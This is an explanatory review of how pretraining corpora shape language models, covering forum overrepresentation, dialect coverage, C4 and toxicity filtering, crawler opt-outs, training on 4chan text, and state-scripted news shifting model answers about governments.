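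These errors contribute to pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because they believe the others support it. Participants in Lee and colleagues' third survey underestimated how much other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content online. The researchers told about half of the 611 participants the true Reddit figure. Those participants made this mistake less often and thought the country was in less moral decline, but they were no less cynical about people and no more trusting.

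Pluralistic ignorance can then affect the record. If most people wrongly believe that others approve of scolding litterers, they will keep their doubts to themselves, and the scolders will write an even larger share of the posts. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* similarly argues that a robot that learned norms by asking people what they prefer would follow some norms that many of them wish their community would drop. The same argument applies to any method that assumes people reveal their real preferences in what they say or do, which would include learning from a corpus.

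### African American Language in open corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) checked how well open pretraining corpora represent African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans and some other people speak. For example, speakers can say "he be driving" to mean he drives habitually, and can leave out "is", as in "he running".

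The researchers searched 12 corpora using a classifier, built on Twitter data, that estimates how closely a text's wording matches that of different demographic groups. They counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely label.

| Corpus | Documents labelled as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
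| C4, before removal of documents with listed words | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4, after removal | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text | 0.0009% |

Even these tiny shares include many false positives. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts where the classifier was least confident, but only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The annotators read only texts that the classifier had selected, so their work doesn't show how many texts in African American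 Language it missed.

Many of the texts in filtered C4 that did have features of the variety were also unrepresentative. The annotators thought 51% of them were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't look as if a person had written them. Others came from companies using slang to sell things, or from forum users who exaggerated it. At least 12% of the documents shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but not a record of how people talk at home. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on this no more than chance would predict, so that figure is unreliable.

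Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters of the kind that developers use to select text by language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to keep White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia, than African American Language. Within African American Language, 11 of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than tweets or lyrics. Most filters would therefore keep the most natural examples, but such transcripts are scarce online. The researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

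The study measured language, not conduct. Many speakers of African American Language write to strangers in standard English, so a corpus can record their conduct without recording how they talk among themselves. But it may lack their conversations about how to treat a rude neighbour.

### Does a model make the same mistake as a reader?

A person reading a social media feed sees mostly one register, whereas a model's corpus usually combines forum posts with books, news, reference works and even research on how unrepresentative forum posts are. A model can learn to expect different behaviour in anecdotes and in surveys only if it can tell the two apart. Deas and colleagues note that pretraining text isn't labelled by genre or register, so the model must infer both from clues such as layout, spelling and usernames.

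If a model does this well, its answer to a question about litter resembles a weighted average:

P(confrontation | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(confrontation | s, prompt)

Here s is a type of source, and the sum covers all the types in the corpus. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that confrontation appears in 77% of accounts in forum posts and 10% of those in survey reports. If a prompt reads like a forum post, the forum's weight might be 90%, and the prediction would be about 70%. If it reads like a questionnaire, the forum's weight might be 10%, and the same model could predict about 17%. The model's default prediction of how people behave depends on which source a plain question resembles, and post-training can change that.

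A model can't work out how many people wrote a set of posts just by recognising the platform. Lee and colleagues' participants were right about the volume of posts but wrong about how many people wrote them, and a model could easily make the same mistake. Pretraining teaches it to predict what posts contain, and the training data often won't show that 20 angry posts came from one account. A model trained on text about Pew Research Center's findings may be able to state that 10% of users wrote 97% of the political tweets. It may still fail to apply that fact when asked what people are like, just as assistants can describe a distribution correctly and then fail to sample from it.

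*Does ChatGPT have sociolinguistic competence?* (Duncan, 2024) provides some indirect evidence about a model's default language. Duncan had ChatGPT generate sociolinguistic interviews like Labov's, then examined seven grammatical features. ChatGPT hardly ever used the forms that grammar books treat as wrong. It left out "that" in sentences such as "she said he left" about as often as people do, but without the social differences found among real speakers. Duncan attributes the results to both the training corpus and later training on human feedback. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but in this test its default language was closer to careful, standard English than to the language of a forum. This is weak evidence of what it has learned about conduct, because a model can write formal prose and still overestimate how often strangers argue about litter.

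The evidence that platform text shifts a model's picture of how people behave is weaker than the evidence that it misleads people. Kumar, Lee and Pew Research Center studied people and their posts, and Deas and colleagues studied corpora without training models on them. A direct test would train two models on corpora that differ only in their share of forum text, then ask both, without hinting at any platform, how strangers respond to litter. If the model trained on more forum text predicted more confrontation, platform text would be shifting its default. If both gave the same answer, that would suggest the models can discount a vocal minority better than Lee and colleagues' participants did.

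## What do moderation and filtering remove, and does the model change?

Suppose a woman writes on a local forum that she told a man to pick up his wrapper and he swore at her. Before a model can train on her post, a moderator may remove it, she may delete it, the forum may block crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically), or the developer's filters may discard the page. Together these steps determine k(b) in the formula, the chance that a record reaches the corpus. Outsiders can check some of these steps much better than others.

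| Step | Who removes the text | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | The platform or its volunteers | Some platforms' removals, such as those on Reddit |
| Deletion | The writer | Little, unless someone saved an earlier copy |
| Restrictions on crawlers | The site's owner, or the company that runs its software | Public instruction files, with older copies in Common Crawl |
| Deduplication and quality filters | The model developer | Published rules for open corpora, often nothing for commercial ones |
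| Toxicity filters | The model developer | The same, plus "before" and "after" copies of one corpus, C4 |

The effect of moderation and deletion depends on timing. Common Crawl collects pages in periodic snapshots. If a moderator removes a post before the crawler arrives, no later step can restore it. If the moderator removes it afterwards, the copy stays in the snapshot, and a developer may train on text that the platform took down. Many of the missing posts were probably harmless, as were most of the removed posts in Zhou and colleagues' Reddit data.

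### What C4 kept and discarded

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the first documentation of a web-scale corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). C4 comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and was used to train T5, an early language model. Dodge and colleagues also published three versions of C4, so anyone can compare the text the filters removed with the text they kept.

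| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before any other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the blocklist as well (the standard C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

About a third of the English pages, and a ninth of their text, reached the finished corpus. Most of the loss came from rules about form, which dropped lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and pages with fewer than five sentences. Much of what they removed was presumably menus and other clutter. But people often leave the full stop off a casual message, so these rules probably removed more chat than news.

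The largest source in C4 was Google's patent site. Wikipedia, newspapers and open-access journals were also among the top 25 sites, which overlapped little with the sites people visited most. Patents and journal articles contain almost nothing about everyday behavior, such as how people act on a bus. About 51% of the pages came from servers in the United States, and servers in India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as US servers did, although a server's location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives.

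The blocklist discarded any document that contained even one word from a list of obscenities, originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining text, because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. The discarded documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. One swear word can remove a whole forum thread, including the posts that contain no swearing.

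When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the discarded documents by their wording, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample, in which 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about dating or marriage. The list also removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled African American English, compared with 6% of those labelled White-aligned.

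In the litter example, a blocklist could give a model trained on the filtered text a better idea of how often people object but a worse idea of how they do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that somebody swears in two of the three accounts of confrontation, the same rate as in real confrontations, and that the list removes three quarters of the accounts with swearing. That leaves 0.5 accounts with swearing, 1 without, and the 0.9 accounts of litter being ignored. Confrontation falls from 77% of all accounts to 63%, which is closer to the true 10%, but the share of confrontations with swearing falls from an accurate 67% to 33%.

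### Filtering by site and by style

Many later corpora exclude whole sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, aimed at fraud, pornography, violence and gambling. It also reports that commonly used lists wrongly include popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites. OSCAR, the multilingual corpus in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), used a list designed mainly to control internet access in schools. The list's 3.7 million adult entries include some social networks because their users may post adult material.

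*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) excluded all of 5ch.net, a huge anonymous forum. Its other thresholds were set to catch as many harmful sites as possible, even though this was known to exclude many harmless ones too. If anonymous forums contain both confessions and hostility that people otherwise keep out of public view, excluding a forum removes both.

Quality filters select for style. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers usually train a classifier to recognise text resembling a reference collection, then keep the web pages that resemble it most. The reference collection for GPT-3 was Wikipedia, books and a set of web pages called WebText, and for LLaMA it was pages that Wikipedia cites. A council's report on litter would probably pass such a filter more easily than two neighbours'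 complaints about it.

Developers also remove duplicates. If 500 sites reprint a story about a fight over a wrapper, deduplication can reduce it to a few copies, which brings the corpus closer to one account per event. Deduplication would not merge retellings that 500 people wrote in their own words.

Developers document these choices unevenly. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2023 that the developers of many of the most prominent models had not said how they selected the text, and that those who listed their filters rarely explained them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) drew on 55 technical reports and sorted their filters for harmful content into eight strategies.

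However, these records of filtering don't show what moderators removed. All three versions of C4 start from the April 2019 crawl, so none includes posts that moderators deleted before then. OSCAR annotates its documents, but its adult label comes from the blocklist, not from platform moderators. The more recent FineWeb-Edu keeps the address and collection date of each passage. A researcher could use these to check whether a page has since disappeared, but not what had been removed from it before it was crawled.

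### Sites that turn AI crawlers away

When Common Crawl took the snapshot used to build C4, few sites tried to keep AI developers out. Since 2023, many have done so through robots.txt, a public file that specifies which crawlers should stay out of some or all of a site. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file.

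According to *terms.txt* (2026), an audit of major corpora found almost no such restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of the tokens, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Sites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4 and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, was blocked by 10.6% of them and by 25.2% of the top thousand. Among 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% blocked it. Of the outlets that a media-rating site considered highly factual, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rated low for factuality. Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%). *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar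 gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

It is less clear how much this blocking has changed corpora. In FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn, the share of tokens from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because in their discussion they report much larger increases when comparing different periods. They found no fall in educational quality. Old snapshots also reduce the effect of blocking, because they keep text from sites that have since blocked crawlers. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from sites that now block its crawler.

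These findings are mostly about news and politics. A newspaper that blocks crawlers also withholds its court reports, obituaries and advice columns, which describe ordinary conduct, but neither study measured that loss.

The person who wrote a text often has no part in the decision to withhold it. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites from Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Only 0.70% of the German sites and 3.82% of the Czech ones opted out of AI training. In the Czech and Slovak lists, the default settings of web-shop platforms and hosting companies produced more than 70% of the opt-outs. When a company opted its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites stayed opted out, but at most 2.1% of owners opted out when they had to switch the setting on themselves.

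Defaults at larger companies could therefore matter more than the views of millions of site owners. In August, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now disallows training by default on sites funded by advertising. Some crawlers gather pages for both search and training, so a site that refused training could also vanish from search results until September, when Cloudflare introduced controls for refusing training while staying in search (*Have it both ways*, 2026).

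An opt-out doesn't always keep a text out of a corpus. In Lawenda's data, only 18% of the Hungarian sites that blocked AI crawlers by name, and 53% of the Polish ones, also blocked Common Crawl. The rest could still end up in its archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers with licensing deals admit OpenAI's crawlers but block others. An open corpus such as FineWeb is therefore an imperfect guide to what a commercial model was trained on.

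### How removing toxic posts changes a discussion

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured how moderation would change the range of opinions and subjects in a discussion. They took 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US accounts and scored each for toxicity with Perspective, the tool that Kumar and colleagues used on Reddit. They then removed those above a chosen score and compared the rest with the full set.

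For the comparison, a language model turned each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, known as an embedding. Tweets with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the whole collection forms a cloud of points. The researchers measured the change in the cloud with the Bhattacharyya distance:

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the cloud before and after removal, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe its spread before and after, and Σ is the average of the two spreads. The first term grows when the centre moves, and the second grows when the spread changes. If neither changes, D is zero.

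When the researchers removed tweets at random, D stayed at about zero. Removing the 3% of tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8 raised D about as much as deleting four randomly chosen topics out of 67, which removed 6% of the tweets. Removing toxic tweets therefore had about twice the effect per tweet. About 96% of the change came from a smaller spread. Moderation of this kind mostly removes unusual tweets and barely moves the centre of the discussion.

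Habibi and colleagues tested whether their results merely reflected the loss of rude words, which could cluster together in the embeddings. They used regression to remove everything in the embeddings that the toxicity score could predict, and the results hardly changed. This suggests that topics were disappearing along with the rude words. Insults against politicians lost the largest share of tweets, followed by tweets about racism.

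The simulation may understate the effect of real moderation. The researchers could use only the 432,882 of 498,901 accounts that were still active in early 2022, so 13% of the original sample was missing. Some of those users had presumably left, and others may have been banned. The remaining tweets had also survived whatever moderation Twitter had already applied. But the simulation may also overstate the effect, because human moderators can consider context that a fixed toxicity threshold ignores.

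The main results cover political talk, but a sample of a million general tweets showed the same pattern, which makes it more plausible that moderation also narrows the record of everyday life. People often use insults as punishment, so a filter that looks for insults will tend to remove the angrier ways people enforce norms. Habibi and colleagues also cite evidence that moderation wrongly catches people who describe racism they have experienced, and such posts are reports of a broken norm. However, the study did not train a model on either set of tweets, and a narrower range of embeddings needn't produce a model with narrower beliefs.

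### Training models on filtered text

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), on versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile. They removed text that Perspective scored as toxic from some versions, and text that a classifier scored as low in quality from others. They then gave every model the same further training on each test task, so that any consistent differences would come from pretraining. The table shows results for C4, starting from a version that had not been filtered with the word blocklist.

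| What the researchers removed | Text kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The least toxic text | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| Text with a toxicity score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Text with a toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Text with a toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
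| Text of low quality (score above 0.9) | 73% | +1.2% | +11.1% | +1.2% |

Filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. Removing everything with a toxicity score above 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and recognition by less than 2%. Recognition fell substantially only under the strictest filter. These results may understate the loss, because every model was trained further on labelled examples of toxic text before the recognition test. C4's word blocklist removed 21% of the text to cut toxic output by 26%, while the classifier achieved almost the same cut by removing 14%.

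Quality filtering, by contrast, raised toxic output by 11%. This may be partly because books score highly for quality but contain more profanity and sex than any other source in the Pile. Dropping books from the Pile cut toxic output by 6%. But books can't be the whole explanation, because toxic output also rose when the researchers removed the text with the *best* quality scores.

One of the question-answering categories covers common sense and comes close to everyday norms. It includes SocialIQA, a test about people's motives and reactions in ordinary social situations. When Longpre and colleagues left out the Pile's "social" sources (chat logs, emails, film subtitles and similar text), scores in this category fell by 3.5%, even though those sources made up only about 1% of the text. Scores fell further when the researchers left out computer code (5.8%) or biomedical papers (5.9%), so the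 drop probably has little to do with what the missing text was about and is weak evidence that models learn about social life from conversation.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Removing toxic text before training also removes examples that might help developers control the model later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, varying their share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

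Their reasoning starts from how networks store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ (a vector of length 1), Li and colleagues defined its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

An entanglement value of 0 means that the concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, rare patterns were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has rarely seen it will store it mixed with other concepts, and suppressing it will also damage them.

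Results from the larger models gave this some support. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, one of the model's internal components. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan text, and more of that model's heads yielded unusually high accuracy.

The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Their main method, steering, pushes the activity of 30 selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100, for ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

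| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic. After every treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained without it, although the difference was small with fine-tuning. Past 10%, adding more 4chan text made steering less effective again. On a second set of prompts, weak steering gave a smaller advantage, 20.1 against 24.8.

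Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Li and colleagues found that it raised prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 10% 4chan text, and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the model trained without any. Weak steering raised the error only to 2.65 in the 4chan model, so it looks more useful in practice. These models are small by current standards, and the best proportion of toxic text may well be different in a large one.

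### Rudeness and beliefs about rudeness

Both training studies measured what models write, how well they recognise toxic text and how well they perform on standard tasks. Neither tested what the models predict people will do, which can differ from how the models themselves write. For example, a model that never insults anyone may still wrongly predict that strangers will shout at a man who drops a wrapper.

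Toxicity also depends on how a text is worded, while norms are about how people behave. A toxicity filter would pass a calm description of someone stealing from a colleague but might remove an angry post about the same theft. Much of what people write about everyday manners, such as queueing or taking calls on a train, needs no offensive words, so filters would mainly affect posts written in anger.

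Li and colleagues did not test whether steering a model by suppressing its toxic direction only makes the model itself politer, or also makes it describe other people as politer than they are. In the second case, a model asked how the man with the wrapper responded might leave out the swearing. Their check on ordinary web text would probably not reveal this, because such scenes make up little of that text.

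### Should developers keep examples of bad conduct?

The best argument for filtering is that it reduces toxic output without relying on later training, which can fail. Longpre and colleagues found that a moderate filter prevented a lot of toxic output and only slightly reduced the model's ability to recognize toxicity. Li and colleagues cite findings that later training tends to bypass a model's capacity to produce toxic text without removing it, and that even well-intentioned fine-tuning can bring that capacity back. They take this as a reason to give the model a clearer concept of toxicity, but a developer who plans to release a base model for anyone to modify could just as reasonably take it as a reason to filter.

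The argument against filtering is stronger for norms than the toxicity scores indicate. People seldom write about conduct that goes smoothly, so accounts of breaches are among the few texts in a corpus that show what people expect of each other. A complaint about a racist remark on a bus records the remark, the other passengers' reactions and the writer's judgement. If a filter removes the complaint because it quotes the remark, the model loses evidence about the descriptive norm, the injunctive norm and the metanorm.

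That argument applies less well to 4chan. Its posts contain plenty of hostility, but often among people who approve of it, so a model may learn from them to recognise hostility without learning how most people respond to it. Complaints, court reports and advice columns show that response. A word list can't distinguish these texts from 4chan posts because both contain the same words, and a toxicity classifier may have difficulty for the same reason.

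Toxic text can be labelled instead of deleted. Li and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that keep toxic text in the corpus but attach a toxicity score or a sentence on whether it is toxic. When they then prompted the models for non-toxic text, toxicity on ToxiGen was 22.0 and 19.0, against 32.1 for the ordinary model with a prompt for respectful answers. On the second set of prompts, the labels helped little (28.3 and 30.1, against 31.0). For learning norms, labels have an advantage because they leave the account intact and add some information about how people would judge it.

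Rewriting has the opposite weakness. Habibi and colleagues had a language model rephrase the tweets that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, which cut their average score from 0.71 to 0.26 and distorted the range of topics less than deletion did. That may suit a platform that wants to keep a debate going. But in a training corpus, the rephrased tweets would record civil disagreements that never took place, and a model could not distinguish them from real ones.

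## Does state control of the media carry over into models?

Moderators and dataset filters mostly remove text from a corpus. A state that controls its media can also add text, for example by having many newspapers print the same article. Researchers have traced this influence from government scripts to chatbot answers, though mainly for Chinese politics.

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) coined the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on sanitized text. Such a model may be less likely to express views that censors routinely remove and more likely to express views they allow.

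A state can create the same bias in a body of text by deleting criticism or by adding praise. Suppose that people left to themselves would write 50 critical and 50 favourable accounts of an official. If censors delete 40 of the critical accounts, 17% of the remaining accounts are critical (10 of 60). If state newspapers instead add 200 favourable articles, the critical share is also 17% (50 of 300). A developer could restore the original balance in the second case by removing the state's articles, because all the criticism is still there. In the first case, 40 accounts are missing, and nobody can tell from the remaining text what they contained.

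### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) provided early evidence. China has completely blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015, so people in mainland China mostly use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that was 16 times as large by 2019. Its reviewers check every edit before publication, editors register under their real names, and pages on political figures may cite only government media.

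The researchers trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, so that words used in similar contexts got similar vectors. To measure how favourably an encyclopedia presents a word t, they calculated

s(t) = average of cos(t, p) over positive words p − average of cos(t, q) over negative words q

The cosine is highest when two vectors point the same way. One test used positive words for stability or prosperity and negative words for chaos or decline, in line with the government's own messages. Another used a general dictionary of praise and criticism. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

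| Subject | Stability against chaos | General praise against criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06, not significant |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09, not significant |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents and others the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50, opposite to the prediction |

The result for dissidents is an exception. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike has too little text about these people for the algorithm to learn any clear association. For two thirds of the 18 people they checked, the much smaller Wikipedia had more pages linking to the person. When they tried to create a Baidu Baike page about one of them, the student leader Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

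The embeddings also affected a practical task. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same 2,642 example headlines and changing only the embeddings. The most accurate type of program scored 82.8% with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no problem. But the errors differed, and programs with Baidu Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than those with Wikipedia's. One gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy too.

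This comparison can't separate the effects of censorship from those of other differences between the two encyclopedias. Censorship also affected Wikipedia, the control in this comparison. Yang and Roberts cite evidence that when China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, people outside China also contributed less because they had lost readers.

### Finding scripted news in training data

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so no single test can trace how a newspaper article affects ChatGPT's answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports six studies, each covering part of the path from state media to a model's answers.

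They started with text of known origin. Earlier research had traced 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles to scripts from the central government, and the team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, which contains about 189 million documents. For two documents A and B,

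similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ count how often each sequence of five words appears in A and in B. The researchers counted a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. Two equally long documents with no repeated sequences reach this threshold when they share a fifth of their sequences. Two assistants read samples of pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

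In all, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate ranged from 3.3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate among documents about football and the weather. The method was therefore probably not just picking up stock phrases common to all Chinese writing.

The matching documents outnumber those containing text copied from Chinese Wikipedia by 12 to 1, when both are found by the same search method. The ratio rises to 41 to 1 if only documents from Wikipedia's own site are counted, but that compares passages copied anywhere on the web with the contents of one website. Known government and news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

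The second study looked for traces of the same text in commercial models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases typical of the state's articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web text, each 20 words long. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each phrase and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state's phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. A model can complete a phrase it wasn't trained on if the ending is easy to guess, but the researchers estimated that the state's phrases were less predictable than the others. The models were therefore probably trained on the state's phrases, though this doesn't show that the training changed the opinions they express.

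### What extra scripted news does to a model

To test for an effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues gave more pretraining to Llama 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of one kind:

- news that the government had scripted
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, with similar topics, dates and lengths
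- other Chinese web text of similar length from CulturaX

The web text controls for the effect of training on more Chinese, and the unscripted news controls for the effect of training on coverage of the same events. Every copy then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had not received the extra pretraining.

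After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets had the same effect, but a smaller one. Training on more Chinese text and more state-controlled news therefore explains part of the change, and the scripts added to it.

One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on general web text answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described China as a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news described it as a democracy.

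The 80% figure shows how often the new answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change of tone in most answers could produce it. The order of training also matters, because Llama was trained on the Chinese articles last and models tend to be influenced more by recent training data. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be scattered among far more text. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they present the experiment as a demonstration that the mechanism can work. It doesn't measure how strong the effect is in ChatGPT.

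The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share many written characters with Simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. Answers in Traditional Chinese changed most, followed by those in Japanese and then Korean. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones.

### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

If state media influence a commercial model mostly in Chinese, the model should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine research assistants comparing them couldn't tell which language each was originally in. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time,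 which is no better than chance. The result for China therefore can't be due to Chinese answers, or their translations, always sounding more favourable.

The team then had language models judge answers to a larger set of questions about six countries. For questions about China, the answer in Chinese was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For both companies, the larger model had the larger gap. Answers about Britain and the United States were not clearly more favourable in either language. Some models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese.

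Researchers' questions might not resemble what users ask, so the fifth study used questions people had actually asked. It took 822 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer websites. The gap appeared again in all four models. In a sample of the ChatGPT conversations, half of the political requests were for help writing things such as school essays and work documents, so people may pass on the model's wording as their own.

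Another explanation is still possible. People who write in Chinese may think well of China whether or not the state controls the media, and a model could learn that opinion from them.

### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Iceland. They asked four models a total of 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

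The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable answers in its own language were to the people in power, compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the national language were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so. If the cause were just that people write kindly about their own country, national-language answers would be more favourable in free countries too.

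Some languages might also produce warmer answers on any subject. To test this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. It did appear when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. When they used Chinese, it appeared for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet.

The study shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also be poorer, have less text online, or have a narrower group of people writing it, any of which could affect a model. The argument that state control is the cause depends on the match between this pattern and the experiment with Llama.

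### Do newer models behave the same way?

The researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026) that companies had more or less retired the models they first tested by the time the paper appeared in May. They therefore repeated the tests on newer models and published the results on a companion website.

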